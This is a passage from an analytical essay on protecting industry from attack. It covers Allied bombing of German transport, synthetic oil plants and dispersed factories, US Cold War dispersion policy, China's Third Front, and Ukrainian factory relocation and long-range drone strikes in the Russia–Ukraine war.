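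Dispersed factories lost their transport before other industries did. Their small consignments had to pass through marshalling yards, where railway workers sort wagons into trains, and the yards were among the main targets. Components and half-finished goods therefore stopped moving first, while coal deliveries continued for longer. When these began to fail too, the railways' own coal stocks fell from 18 days' supply in October to four and a half days' in February. By March some locomotives in southern Germany stood idle for lack of fuel.

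Dispersal "defeated itself" in that the small factories still had their workers and machines, but the assembly plants could not get engines or subassemblies from them. Total industrial output held up fairly well until November 1944 and then fell in almost every industry from December.

The railways were not the only cause. The Survey's summary report attributes the end of almost all aircraft production except jets in January 1945 to a petrol shortage, whereas its aircraft volume gives more weight to transport. Tank makers had also dispersed much of their production, and their output reached its wartime peak in December 1944, at 1,854 tanks and other armoured vehicles. They may have lasted longer because military traffic had priority on the railways.

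Truck production was still concentrated, and the bombers cut it much more easily. Three companies made most German trucks. A single raid on 6 August 1944 put Opel's plant at Brandenburg out of action for good, and attacks in September and October did much the same to Daimler-Benz. Nobody attacked Ford's plant at Cologne, but its output fell sharply because the bombers had destroyed its component suppliers and its power supply. By December, Germany was making trucks at about 35 per cent of the rate in the first half of the year.

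### Synthetic oil and the repair race

Germany had little crude oil of its own and made most of its fuel, including all its aviation petrol, from coal. Its 13 large synthetic plants, and three smaller ones that opened in 1944, made 316,000 tons a month at their peak, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The USSBS' Eye on Europe*. After sustained attacks began in May 1944, output fell to 107,000 tons in June and 17,000 in September. Aviation petrol production fell even more sharply, from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 in September.

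As it had at Schweinfurt, the government appointed an official with overriding powers, Edmund Geilenberg, who at times had 350,000 people repairing plants, building new ones and moving production underground. But engineers could not easily divide the connected vessels and pipes of an oil plant among workshops in different towns. The dispersed and underground plants were still unfinished when the war ended, a year after the first raids. Fuel stocks lasted about six months, and Germany did not restart production in the time it needed to, before they ran out.

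Crews could still repair the old plants, and did so quickly. The largest, Leuna in central Germany, had a smokescreen and the heaviest concentration of anti-aircraft guns in Europe. The US Strategic Bombing Survey used the plant's records to reconstruct what happened there raid by raid.

| Attacks on Leuna, 1944 | Recovery |
|---|---|
| 12 May | Partly running after about 10 days |
| 28 May | Partly running on 3 June; 75% of capacity by early July |
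| 7 July | Restarted after 2 days; 53% by 19 July |
| 20 July | Restarted after 3 days; 35% by 27 July |
| 28 and 29 July, then five more by 7 October | Closed until 14 October |
| 2 November (small raid) | 28% by 20 November |
| Six heavy raids in November and December | 15% in January, held until nearly the end of the war |

The first two raids on Leuna came 16 days apart. Repairs took ten of those days, so the plant ran for about six, or 38 per cent of the time.

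Even that calculation overstates the defenders' success, because a plant that has restarted is not yet back at full output. After the raid of 28 May, Leuna was idle for six days and then took about a month to reach 75 per cent of capacity. If output rose steadily, it averaged only about a third of capacity over the 40 days before the next raid, although the plant was running for 34 of them. Bombers could therefore wait a few weeks after the plant reopened and still do almost as much harm as if they had returned immediately, because each raid forced it to begin its recovery again.

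Over the summer Leuna's crews learned to restart the plant in two or three days, but the bombers also returned sooner. After the raids of 28 and 29 July, the plant stayed shut for the 26 days until the next attack, which in June would have been ample time to restart. The damage had presumably built up until repairs took longer. From the first raid to the end of the war, the plant's output averaged 9 per cent of capacity.

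Keeping Leuna from recovering took 22 attacks and 18,328 tons of bombs, half as much again as the Allies dropped on Schweinfurt in the whole war. With a long enough pause, the plant would probably have recovered. Hüls, one of Germany's main synthetic rubber plants, was just as hard to move. After bombers attacked it in June 1943, it closed for a month, reached 72 per cent of capacity after three months and returned to full output after seven. A plant that engineers cannot move or divide can survive through repair if the attacks stop for long enough.

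The oil plants also supplied other industries, which stopped when the plants did. The largest synthetic rubber plant, at Schkopau, depended on hydrogen from Leuna and closed when Leuna did. Two of the oil plants had produced 60 per cent of Germany's synthetic nitrogen, which went into explosives and fertiliser. Officials maintained explosives production for a while by cutting the share of nitrogen that went to farms, which is broadly consistent with Olson's argument. By the end of 1944 they had almost nothing left to cut, and factories were filling shells with explosive mixed with rock salt.

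Germany had much less room to substitute for fuel than for ball bearings. Fuel had been scarce throughout the war, so few inessential users remained. The air force cut pilot training and shortened the test run for new aircraft engines from two hours to half an hour. Early in 1945, Soviet troops overran 1,200 German tanks that had no petrol. Bombing and the Soviet capture of the Romanian oilfields in August 1944 both contributed to the shortage.

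### Limits on the attackers

For most of the war, most bombs missed their targets. The air forces defined the target area as a circle with a radius of 1,000 feet around the aiming point, and over the whole war only about 20 per cent of bombs aimed at precision targets fell inside it. The circle covered about 72 acres, while a typical German aircraft plant occupied 30 or 40 acres, including gaps between the buildings. If the bombs inside the circle fell evenly, about one in ten of the bombs aimed at a plant landed on its site. By February 1945, 70 per cent of bombs fell in the target area, but many of the factories had dispersed by then.

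The attackers also had trouble returning to bomb the same targets. On 14 October 1943 they lost 27 per cent of the bombers they sent to Schweinfurt, and a force with that loss rate on every raid would have little more than a quarter of its aircraft left after four raids. Long-range fighter escorts solved this problem early in 1944, but supporting the invasion of France and bombing oil plants then took priority over attacking the aircraft industry. The US Strategic Bombing Survey counted 130 aircraft industry targets, of which 47 were attacked only once and another 30 twice.

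Poor intelligence lengthened the pauses between attacks. Analysts who studied aerial photographs judged damage to airframe buildings well, but more than 60 per cent of their estimates of damage to the equipment inside were poor. The committee that chose the targets relied largely on these reports when it took plants off the priority list, so a factory that had lost its roof but still had working machines could drop off the list while it was recovering. In the first half of 1944 the Allies thought Germany was making 655 single-engine fighters a month, but the true figure was 1,581.

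Once the industry dispersed, Allied analysts lost track of many of the new sites. Messerschmitt hid more than a dozen small factories in woods in southern Germany. One of them, at Horgau, had 21 wooden buildings with green roofs under the treetops, where 845 people made wings, noses and tails for jet fighters. The company said that a similar forest factory took two months to build, while an underground plant was still unfinished after ten months. The Allies never found any of the forest factories, but their pilots found and destroyed many of the finished jets, which the company had half hidden beside the motorway it used as a runway.

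But dispersal did not remove every weak point. The Survey concluded that the Allies should have attacked stages of production before final assembly, such as the forges that made crankshafts, the makers of propeller blades and a few foundries that produced complicated castings for jet engines. The Allies mostly overlooked these sites because they did not know how much depended on them. A spy or an AI system with access to the manufacturers' records would have had this information.

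The Allies' most serious omission may have been the German power system, which they never attacked apart from isolated raids. This was partly because planners believed that the grid could replace power lost in one region with power from another. The US Strategic Bombing Survey found that they were wrong. Germany had been short of power since the start of the war, and officials feared, according to secret minutes, that the Allies would discover how vulnerable the system was. The loss of five large power stations would have removed 8 per cent of generating capacity, the loss of 45 almost 40 per cent, and the loss of 95 more than half. Power stations and substations were also slow and difficult to repair. The Survey judged that early attacks on them would have had serious effects on war production.

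Nobody can test the Survey's judgment about power stations, and the planners who chose Schweinfurt had been just as confident about ball bearings. Leuna alone needed 22 attacks, so a campaign against 45 power stations would have needed a great many, especially if repair crews had worked as fast as they did there. But some of the wartime evidence supports the Survey. Raids in late 1944 crippled the Ruhr steelworks mainly by cutting off their electricity, gas, water and transport, while most of the furnaces survived. Factories can replace some kinds of bearing with others, but few have a substitute for mains power. Russia has since begun a long campaign against Ukraine's grid, where crews again try to repair the damage before the next attack.

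## Moving industry before an attack: the United States in the 1950s and China's Third Front

Germany and the Soviet Union moved their factories only once they were under attack. They still had time, because the armies and air forces of the 1940s needed months to do serious damage. After nuclear weapons were developed, one aircraft could destroy a city along with its factories, and a government that waited for the first attack might have nothing left to move.

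The alternative is to move or spread out industry in peacetime, as the United States and China both tried to do during the Cold War. American officials offered firms modest rewards for building outside the cities, with little effect. China's leaders ordered factories into the mountains and spent a large part of the country's investment on them for more than a decade.

### Spacing out American factories

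In September 1948 the National Security Resources Board, a federal agency that planned for wartime mobilisation, warned that dense clusters of factories were inviting targets and that plants spaced apart would better survive an atomic attack. Companies took little notice and spent about 18 billion dollars a year on new plant and equipment, largely in areas that were already industrial. Then the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb, and war broke out in Korea. On 10 August 1951 President Truman, in his *Statement of Policy on Industrial Dispersion* (1951), told every federal department to start favouring dispersed sites.

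Truman left existing factories where they were, because part of their efficiency came from being close together and he did not want the remedy to "become worse than the ill". His policy instead offered incentives to new and expanding industries. A company that chose a site far enough from likely targets would have a better chance of a defence contract, an emergency loan or a share of scarce building materials. It could also get a "certificate of necessity", which let it write off the cost of a new plant against tax much faster than usual.

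This tax break was worth less than it sounds. Suppose a plant costs 10 million dollars, the tax rate on profits is 50 per cent, and the firm may deduct the cost over five years instead of twenty. Its tax bill falls by 1 million dollars a year for five years, instead of 250,000 a year for twenty. The firm saves 5 million either way, so the benefit is in effect an interest-free loan from the government. Higher labour or transport costs at a worse site could easily cancel it out.

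Truman's statement gave no distances. Time's *Spread Out* reported that new defence plants had to be 10 to 20 miles from established industrial centres or other key plants. The American Planning Association's *Impact of Large Industries on Small Communities* reports that an official booklet, *Is Your Plant a Target?*, suggested building perhaps 10 miles beyond a city's core and leaving a mile or so between neighbouring plants. At that distance a factory could still hire workers and buy from suppliers in the city, which kept the policy cheap.

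Even this mild version met resistance. A month earlier, members of Congress from New England, the Middle Atlantic and the Great Lakes had defeated an attempt by Albert Rains of Alabama to force new defence plants into less populated inland areas, because their own heavily industrial states stood to lose the jobs. The government soon used the tax break for other purposes as well. In December 1953, Eisenhower's *Memorandum Approving Defense Procurement Policies in Aid of Areas of Economic Distress* endorsed a larger fast write-off for defence plants in places with high unemployment, which were not necessarily the places least likely to be bombed.

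It is hard to tell how many firms complied. The American Planning Association noted that factories had been spreading out from American cities for some time before 1951, so a new plant on the edge of a town is weak evidence that a firm was following the policy. JF Ptak Science Books (2015), a blog on the history of science, quotes a 1960 government plan as stating that "there is no active program of dispersion".

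By then the spacing no longer made much sense. A bomb of about 20 kilotons, the size the Soviet Union had tested in 1949, wrecks ordinary factory buildings out to about a mile. In November 1952 the United States tested a hydrogen device of about 10 megatons, 500 times as powerful, and in 1955 the Soviet Union tested a hydrogen bomb of more than a megaton. The radius of blast damage grows with the cube root of the explosive power, so a 10-megaton bomb reaches about eight times as far as a 20-kiloton one and destroys an area of about 200 square miles instead of 3. Dozens of plants spaced a mile apart could be inside that area. A plant ten miles from the city centre would escape the worst of the blast only if the bomb fell close to its aiming point, and it would still have to cope with fallout.

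Long-range missiles then cut the warning from hours to about half an hour. As the two arsenals grew into the thousands, an enemy had enough warheads to aim one at each important plant, wherever it stood. Total American spending on civil defence fell from 750 million dollars in 1962 to less than 100 million in the late 1970s. The Heritage Foundation's *The New Case for Civil Defense*, which argued for reversing the cuts, attributes them to the belief that civil defence made no sense without a way to stop Soviet missiles.

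### The argument over Soviet industry

In the 1970s some Americans suspected that the Soviet Union had kept dispersing its industry after the United States stopped. Soviet military writers did recommend dispersal. The CIA (1976) circulated a summary of an article by a Soviet marshal who wanted new factories built away from cities and close to raw materials. He proposed that in a crisis the authorities secretly evacuate people who were not working, while the shifts on duty kept the city factories running with shelters nearby. A U.S. intelligence report from the same year, the *Secret Interagency Intelligence Memorandum on Russian civil defense for nuclear war* (1976), covers the siting of Soviet industry, its reserve capacity, underground plants and emergency relocation. Meanwhile, Boeing was testing whether industrial plants could be shielded against nuclear attack, and gave its first results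 to a committee of the U.S. Congress. If shielding worked, a country that had prepared its factories might recover from a nuclear war much sooner than one that had not.

A 1978 CIA assessment, summarised by Atomic Archive, found that Soviet civil defence had picked up pace since the late 1960s but was "not a crash effort". The CIA judged that the Soviet Union probably had enough blast shelters for nearly all of its leadership, but found little protection of economic installations and little dispersal of industry. It also found apathy and bureaucratic problems.

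The dispute continued, partly because Soviet texts and Soviet practice differed. One civil defence manual praised dispersed industry for aiding economic growth as well as protection, but there was little evidence that the government had made dispersal national policy. The Soviet Union had better reason than most countries to value factories beyond an enemy's reach, and it could order managers to move wherever it chose. If it dispersed little industry, the most likely reason is cost, which had also kept its arms industry in the west before 1941.

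### China's Third Front

China had already moved factories inland once, after Japan invaded in 1937. In 1936, machinery and materials for other industries made up less than 10 per cent of industrial output in the western province of Sichuan. By 1943, with the Nationalist government based there, the share was 40 per cent. After the war, most of the workers who had moved to Sichuan and many of the factories went back to the coast, and the province's output fell. The economist Barry Naughton describes this episode in *The Third Front* (1988), the first serious study of the much larger programme that followed.

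In May 1964 Mao Zedong objected to a draft five-year plan that concentrated on the coast and on consumer goods, because he wanted an inland base ready before the next war. The United States had bases around China and was sending more forces to Vietnam, Soviet troops were gathering on the northern border, and China did not yet have an atomic bomb. Meyskens describes in *The Third Front Campaign* how Mao divided the country into a First Front along the coast, a Second Front behind it and a Third Front in the centre and west, where the Communist Party would secretly build a second industrial base. Other leaders hesitated because their last big industrial drive, the Great Leap Forward, had ended in a famine that killed tens of millions. They agreed in August 1964, after American aircraft bombed North Vietnam.

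Third Front planners had to put plants near mountains, spread them out, hide them and, where necessary, build them in caves. *Industrialization from Scratch* (Fan and Zou, 2017) explains that they also wanted sites along existing railways so that building could start quickly. These aims were hard to reconcile. *Third Front Railroads and Industrial Modernity in Late Maoist China* (Meyskens, 2015) finds that new main lines often ran well away from the factories they served, so builders had to add roads and branch lines.

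The Third Front combined new construction with relocation. Officials moved 380 industrial units inland from the east, and coastal provinces built their own "small Third Fronts". Shandong, for example, moved 16 machinery factories from its coastal cities into its mountains.

*Patterns of China's Regional Development Strategy* (Yang 1990) gives the share of state investment that went to the whole interior, including places outside the Third Front.

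| Period | Interior's share of state investment |
|---|---|
| 1953–57 | 55.9% |
| 1958–62 | 59.4% |
| 1963–65 | 62.5% |
| 1966–70 | 70.6% |
| 1971–75 | 60.5% |
| 1976–80 | 54.2% |
| 1981–83 | 49.8% |

The Third Front looks like a modest change in the table because the interior was already getting more than half of the money before 1964. The draft plan that Mao rejected is a better comparison. It would have given 70 per cent of investment to the coast, 20 per cent to inland regions and 10 per cent to areas in between. If the regions roughly match, Mao's decision moved about 40 per cent of state investment in 1966–70, or some 36 billion yuan, away from the coast. Meyskens also puts the Third Front's share of the national construction budget at about 40 per cent from 1964 to 1980.

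China built the Third Front in two waves. The first concentrated on the south-west, and Sichuan's share of national investment rose from 7.5 per cent in 1963–65 to 13.3 per cent in the next five years. The Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign against supposed enemies within the Party, disrupted the work in late 1966. Fighting on the Soviet border in 1969 set off the second wave, mostly in central and north-western China. It subsided in 1972, when relations with the United States improved.

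About 15 million people took part in the Third Front, most of them from the countryside, and they often worked by hand instead of with machines. About 2,100 died building the railway from Chengdu to Kunming. Haste also caused delays, because poor construction took years to repair. Workers finished only one of the major railways before 1970, and more than half did not open until after 1973. Much of the Third Front was still unfinished in 1969, when Chinese leaders most feared a Soviet attack.

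### The Second Automobile Works

Mao ordered a second vehicle factory in 1952, according to CarNewsChina's *The Big Read* (2022). Officials first planned to build it in Wuhan, a large industrial city on the Yangtze. After the break with the Soviet Union, they chose Shiyan, a mountainous area with some 80 deep valleys in the same province. Time's *False Alarm* calls Shiyan a contender for the worst place to put a car plant, because parts suppliers and customers would struggle to reach it and Wuhan was four hours away by train.

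The Shiyan factory got some of the country's best people and machines. Skilled workers at China's first car works, in the north-eastern city of Changchun, competed to go to Shiyan because they believed the industry's future was there. Naughton argues in *The “Third Front” after Sixty Years* (2024) that this made the Third Front more expensive than its budget suggests, because the older factories lost their best staff and equipment.

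Builders spread the plant over several valleys, so parts had to travel between them, much as they had between Germany's dispersed aircraft plants. Limited military production began in the late 1960s and civilian production in the mid-1970s. The plant did not reach its designed capacity until 1986, according to the National Academies Press' *Personal Cars and China*. That was 18 years after officials picked the site and 14 years after the fear of war eased.

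Naughton writes that the plant made very few trucks in the mountains. Tang reports in *China's Motown* that the company, now called Dongfeng, moved its car assembly to Wuhan in 2003 but left its truck plant in Shiyan, so Naughton overstates the move in writing that the whole enterprise eventually went to Wuhan. The plant was a poor investment for its first two decades but became the base of a lasting truck industry.

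### What the Third Front cost and what it left

Many plants did much worse. Naughton found that some produced nothing and others made tiny batches more or less by hand. A steelworks at Jiuquan, in the north-west, produced 620,000 tons of pig iron in 1985 but only 5,900 tons of steel. Planners put a bearing factory 80 kilometres from the nearest city, at a site where the water turned out to be contaminated, so lorries had to bring in drinking water for years. In 1984 the Chinese government judged 48 per cent of the projects worth developing further and abandoned the rest.

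Yang's figures give a rough idea of the economic cost. In 1983 the interior had 57 per cent of China's industrial assets but produced 41 per cent of its industrial output. Each yuan of assets there yielded about 0.92 yuan of output a year, against 1.78 on the coast. Yang blames the gap on inexperienced workers, weaker management and poor transport. The comparison makes the Third Front look a little worse than it was, since it covers the whole interior, and heavy industry needs more capital than light industry wherever it is. Even so, Naughton concluded in 1988 that the programme had done more far-reaching damage to China's development than the disruption of the Cultural Revolution.

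The plants that survived became more useful once the country around them had developed. Southwest Aluminium, in Chongqing, began construction in July 1965, rolled its first plate in 1970 and started up a 30,000-ton forging press in 1974. One of its engineers told Chongqing Daily (*西南铝*, 2024) that the plant supplies more than half of the aluminium in the C919, China's first large modern airliner. Meyskens credits the Third Front with 8,000 kilometres of railway, which joined much of western China to the national network.

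Fan and Zou tested whether the Third Front had helped local economies beyond its own plants. Planners had chosen sites for their rugged terrain and nearby railways, so the economists could compare places that were otherwise alike but had received different amounts of investment. Where Third Front plants employed one percentage point more of the local workforce in 1985, private manufacturers employed 2.1 percentage points more in 2004, a large effect when their average share was only about 2.6 per cent. Private firms there were also about 10 per cent more productive. But the new plants helped poor regions no more than they would have helped richer ones, and the interior was less productive to begin with. The published version, *Industrialization from scratch* (Fan and Zou, 2021), concludes that the programme reduced regional inequality and probably made the national economy less efficient.

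The Third Front did leave lasting inland capacity, but China paid far more for it than necessary. Naughton points to the Soviet steelworks at Magnitogorsk, in the Urals. It stood in an old iron-making region, and in the 1950s it was still the cheapest supplier to the Moscow area, even after transport costs. A factory built out of an enemy's reach need not be a bad investment if its site also suits the industry.

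### Paying for protection every year

Owners who move a factory before an attack don't need warning when it comes, but they still need years of peace to build the new plant. Southwest Aluminium took five years to roll its first plate and nine to get its big press running, whereas most Soviet plants in 1941 had only weeks or months. Advance dispersal therefore has to begin long before anyone can say whether an attack will come, or from where.

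Moving industry also costs money in every year without an attack. Suppose a country puts a third of its industrial capital in remote sites where it produces half as much, roughly the gap in Yang's figures. The country loses a sixth of its potential output every year. If the chance of an attack is one in twenty each year, the remote plants must save more than three years' worth of output in an attack to make up for this loss. If the chance is one in a hundred, they must save nearly 17 years' worth. A government that fears conquest may reasonably accept such a loss, and Meyskens defends the Third Front partly because its purpose was national defence. The same calculation applies to the chip factories that governments now subsidise abroad as insurance.

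Political support rarely matches this timetable. In the United States, the idea faded in less than ten years, while the country was still building factories that could have followed the rules. In China, the spending continued after the fear of war had passed. Leaders were reluctant to abandon half-finished projects, and about a third of the construction budget still went to the Third Front until the late 1970s.

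Because nobody attacked either country, the costs are much better known than the benefits. China's hidden plants might have escaped bombers, as Messerschmitt's forest workshops did. But they depended on a few railways with thousands of bridges and tunnels, and Germany's dispersed factories had failed when its railways did. Meyskens doubts that the unfinished lines would have been much use in a war before the mid-1970s, though he adds that China had made good use of similarly crude railways in Korea. Naughton thinks the plants might or might not have survived a nuclear attack.

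The peace also does not show that the Third Front kept enemies away. Its defenders in China describe it as a signal that the country would fight a long war if necessary. Naughton argues that it was purely symbolic and never gave China any concrete military benefit. China also tested its first atomic bomb in October 1964, two months after its leaders approved the Third Front, so there is no way to separate the factories' effect on China's enemies from the bomb's.

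## Factory moves and long-range strikes in the Russia–Ukraine war

Nobody attacked the factories that China hid in its mountains, but both Russia and Ukraine have had to protect their industry from attack since Russia's full-scale invasion on 24 February 2022. Ukrainian firms have moved west, away from the Russian army, and Ukrainian drones have reached the Urals, where the Soviet government sent nearly half of its evacuated factories in 1941.

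### Ukraine's relocation programme

In March 2022 the Ukrainian government offered to help firms move out of the war zone. According to *Ukrainian government launches a program of evacuation of enterprises*, by the law firm Asters, the government gave priority to strategic enterprises and to makers of essential goods for civilians and the army. Firms applied online with their company details and a description of what they could make. Officials looked for a building, arranged transport, and helped each firm house its staff, hire new workers, and find suppliers and customers. The state railway, Ukrzaliznytsia, and the post office, Ukrposhta, moved the equipment.

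The quality of this help varied by region. The economist Kateryna Nikolaiets reports in *Regional Aspects of Utilizing the Potential of Relocated Enterprises in Ukraine* (2026) that officials in Lviv, near the Polish border, answered enquiries within half an hour and kept an up-to-date digital list of available sites, while other regions could take a month to reply. Lviv received 965 applications early in the war and helped 237 firms to move.

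The Ukrainian government published running totals of relocated enterprises, which Rappler, IANS and Ukrinform reported in articles including *In Ukraine, 800 enterprises relocated*. The totals for late summer 2022 come from the economy ministry's *Relocation* (2022) and *558 Relocated Enterprises Have Already Resumed Work in Safe Regions* (2022).

| Date | Firms moved | Working at the new site | Share working |
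|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2022 | over 250 | 121 | about 48% |
| Early June 2022 | over 600 | 390 | about 65% |
| End of August 2022 | 725 | 528 | 73% |
| Late September 2022 | 745 | 558 | 75% |
| After a year of war | 800 | 623 | 78% |
| October 2023 | 840 | 667 | 79% |

Most of the moves took place in the first six months. By late September 2022 the ministry had received 1,846 applications, but 609 firms had withdrawn theirs, mostly because the Russian army had retreated from their area. Another 37 firms had already moved back. As with the Moscow truck plant ZIS in 1941, many managers prepared to leave with no way of knowing that they would have done better to stay.

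The programme seems to have grown little since. The geographer Volodymyr Lutsyuk (2026), in *Relocation of Ukrainian Enterprises Under Martial Law*, still puts the total at just over 800 firms, about 80 per cent of them working again. Lutsyuk says the programme handled only 11 per cent of all relocations and doubts that it was very useful.

That percentage probably makes the programme look smaller than it was. It is close to the result of dividing the programme's 840 firms by the nearly 8,000 companies that had changed their registered region by 2023, and a company can change its registered address without moving any machines. According to UNN's *Ukrainian businesses are changing locations*, more than 12,000 companies changed their registered address in 2025, fewer than in a normal year before the invasion. Nobody has a reliable count of the factories that moved without state help.

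### What moved and what stayed

More than 40 per cent of the relocated firms were in wholesale or retail trade, and 30 per cent were in manufacturing and processing. Based on the August 2022 total, that is about 220 manufacturers. The Soviet evacuation moved about seven times as many, and those enterprises were far larger on average. Manufacturers were also a minority of the businesses that left the Donetsk region, which has seen some of the heaviest fighting. Donetsk Regional State Administration's *Business Relocation from Donetsk Region* (2026) lists 10,602 businesses that had re-registered elsewhere by April 2026. Of these, only 8.9 per cent were in manufacturing, and 8,219 were individual entrepreneurs.

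Some substantial factories did move. The fire-engine maker Pozhmashyna, in the Chernihiv region, employed 600 people until the invasion forced it to close. Its head, Oleg Averyanov, sent 20 rail wagons of equipment 700 kilometres to Lviv, whereas ZIS had filled nearly 300 times as many. He told Reuters in June that he hoped to start work there by the end of the month with about 100 new recruits. On that schedule, part of the factory would have taken four months to restart. Nikolaiets says it was running in the spring, but Averyanov's date is more likely for actual production.

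Centravis, which makes steel tubes at Nikopol, 20 kilometres from Russian positions, moved about a tenth of its production. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian companies are moving west. It's changing the country's economic map* reports that managers spent two weeks visiting sites in four regions and chose an old factory at Uzhhorod, on the Slovak border. Between October 2022 and February 2023, 15 lorries carried the equipment for making small tubes and engine parts. The government paid about 13,300 dollars towards transport, and the company spent 1 million dollars renovating the building.

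The heaviest plants did not move. The fighting stopped the Azovstal and Illich steelworks in Mariupol, the coke plant at Avdiivka and the Azot chemical works at Sievierodonetsk. Coke plants and blast furnaces are hard to move because coke is baked in brick ovens that can crack if they cool down, and a blast furnace is a large fixed structure. Mykhailo Kolisnyk, a professor at the Kyiv School of Economics, estimated in June 2022 that the relocated firms accounted for no more than 1 to 2 per cent of GDP. A few large farming and metals companies accounted for much more, and their plants could not be moved. The Soviet Union had steelworks in the Urals to fall back on, but Ukraine had no second steel region in the west.

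Warning time also varied by location. Techno-Druk, a label printer outside Kharkiv, was seven kilometres from Russian troops when its staff dismantled 20 tonnes of machinery in May 2022. The company found a haulier for perhaps twice the usual price. In Mariupol, which the Russian army surrounded within days, the owner of a soup factory left on 15 March and saved one refrigerator. She later rebuilt the business north of Kyiv with $400,000 in grants.

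### How the firms fared

Polishchuk, Kornyliuk and colleagues surveyed 58 relocated firms between May and October 2023 for *Running a business during wartime* (2024), which provides the most detailed independent evidence. Only about a third of the firms had moved all their equipment, and a fifth had moved all their staff. Almost half reported higher sales and output than before, though inflation accounts for some of the rise in sales. Twenty-eight per cent had recovered fully, 43 per cent expected to do so within a year, 21 per cent thought it would take longer, and 9 per cent did not expect to recover.

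These results make relocation look more successful than it was. The researchers found their respondents through charities and regional administrations, so firms that had closed were unlikely to take part. Polishchuk and colleagues also think that most of the firms that moved needed little heavy equipment. *Government response on russian war in Ukraine* (2023), which draws on interviews with regional officials, takes the same view. A firm that packs coffee or prints labels can recover within a year, but this is weak evidence that a steelworks could.

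Horiashchenko, Knysh and Bendiuh (2024), in *Organizational and legal assessment of the impact of relocation*, credit the programme with saving more than 35,000 jobs in 2022, but they found almost no innovative firms among those that moved. Some of the best results came from new investment. The Kulinichi bakery company, which moved production from Kharkiv to the Lviv region, spent 20 million euros on a new complex there, according to *Monitoring Successful Cases of Relocated Enterprises and the Contribution to Regional Development*.

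Most firms stayed where they were. UNDP's *Assessment of the Impact of the War* (2024), which covers small and medium-sized firms, found that 64 per cent had suspended operations or closed at some point since the invasion. By October 2023, only 9.6 per cent were still suspended or close to shutting down. Reopening in the same place therefore did far more for the economy than moving.

### Restarting a modern machine tool

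Computers now control most precision machine tools. Some of these machines, unlike the lathes of 1941, will not run after a move until the manufacturer unlocks them.

Japanese builders fit machine tools with detectors that sense when they are moved, because the machines can also make parts for missiles and nuclear weapons. American Machinist's *Yamazaki Initiative Supports Social Responsibility and Export Compliance* reports that Yamazaki Mazak, one of the largest builders, decided to put detectors in every new machine. After any movement, the machine will not restart until somebody enters a new code, which the owner has to request from Mazak. The Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association, in *Manage machine tools made in Japan with precaution* (2024), tells owners to contact the supplier before moving a machine, even to escape a disaster or at their own government's request. Some moves also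 need the consent of Japan's trade ministry. The detector on one type of machine also responds to strong vibration, so a nearby explosion might lock a machine that nobody had moved.

A waiver would help with only some of the obstacles to a restart. Japan's trade ministry could approve every evacuation within a friendly country in a single announcement, and the makers could then issue codes by telephone. The government of the country under attack could not order the makers to issue codes, because the codes belong to a foreign company. It could agree the procedure in advance, but keeping a stock of codes at the factory would weaken the protection against theft. The lock is also useful in wartime, since an invader who captures the machine may be unable to use it.

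Software licences pose a similar problem. A government can suspend their legal terms, but a design program that checks for a licence server or a particular computer still will not open until the vendor makes a change.

Large, accurate machines need a thick concrete foundation to keep them level and absorb vibration, and officials cannot waive that need. New concrete takes about four weeks to reach its design strength. Engineers then have to level the machine, measure its errors with lasers or test bars, and correct them in the controller. Managers can skip some of this work if they accept less accurate parts, which may be good enough for a shell casing but not for a jet engine.

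A shortage of skilled engineers may be the tightest limit when many factories move at once. Suppose a relocated plant has 60 machines, and each takes one engineer two days to set up. Four engineers would finish in 60 × 2 ÷ 4 = 30 working days, or six weeks. If ten such plants moved at once and shared those four engineers, the last would wait more than a year. Locked machines also need a working connection to the manufacturer, so a cyberattack on the manufacturer could leave all its customers' relocated machines idle at once. It isn't clear how often these problems have delayed Ukrainian moves.

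### No safe distance in Ukraine

Moving west protected Ukrainian firms from capture and artillery, but Russian missiles and drones can reach the whole country. Nikolaiets concludes that firms can no longer choose a factory's location by its distance from the front, and that air defence matters more. By spring 2026 about 20 firms were paying for mobile gun crews to shoot down drones. Russia was also systematically attacking railway junctions, depots and locomotives, which affects relocated plants as much as those that stayed.

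Some relocated firms have concluded that they may as well return. In 2025 the front-line region of Kharkiv gained 553 registered companies and Zaporizhzhia, also on the front line, gained 419, while Kyiv lost 793. Some of these moves were only on paper, but Nikolaiets also describes firms going back for their skilled workers and old customers, or because the new site was too expensive.

Ukrainian government policy has also shifted towards protecting and repairing plants. The state now lets private developers build underground space and sell or rent it to arms makers, according to *Russia keeps hitting Ukraine's arms plants* (Vivdych, 2026). In January 2027 it plans to start the "Industrial Ramstein" programme to help plants damaged by Russian attacks rebuild and modernise, according to Ukrinform.

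### Drones from lorries

Russia is about 28 times the size of Ukraine, so it has much more room to place factories out of reach. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, overcame the distance by launching 117 small drones from inside Russia. It had smuggled them in and hidden them under the roofs of wooden cabins on lorries, which drivers parked near several air bases. The roofs opened by remote control to release the drones. The furthest base, Belaya in eastern Siberia, is more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Operators controlled the drones through Russia's mobile phone network, and the drivers reportedly did not know what they were carrying.

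Ukraine said that the drones had hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that they had hit about 20 and destroyed about 10 of those. Even by the American estimate, the loss is serious, because Russia no longer builds most of these bombers.

The attack started within a few kilometres of its targets, so the defenders had no warning and the distance to the border made no difference. Any factory that receives goods by road has lorries near its gates every day. But the SBU took about 18 months to prepare, and the trick is harder to repeat now that Russian police know to search lorries. The drones were also small, and although they could set fire to a fuelled aircraft in the open, a lathe inside a building would probably survive the same charge.

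### Strikes on the Urals and Siberia

Long-range drones do not depend on surprise in this way. Ukraine builds many of its drones in dispersed workshops and has sent them steadily deeper into Russia. On 1 July 2025 they hit a plant in Izhevsk, west of the Urals, killing three people and injuring 35. Witnesses identified it as Kupol, a maker of air defence systems, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Three dead as Ukrainian drones strike defence industry plant* (2025). In February 2026 drones struck another site in the same region. According to CoastTV (2026), a Russian news channel identified it as the Votkinsk missile factory, and officials said 11 people were hurt.

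Also that February, drones attacked Metafrax, a chemical plant in the Perm region more than 1,600 kilometres from Ukraine (RBC-Ukraine, *1,600 km mission*, 2026). Ukrainian intelligence sources had said that an earlier attack damaged the plant's equipment for making urea. Ukrinform's *Ukrainian drones strike chemical plant in Russia's Perm region* reports that the company makes ingredients for explosives.

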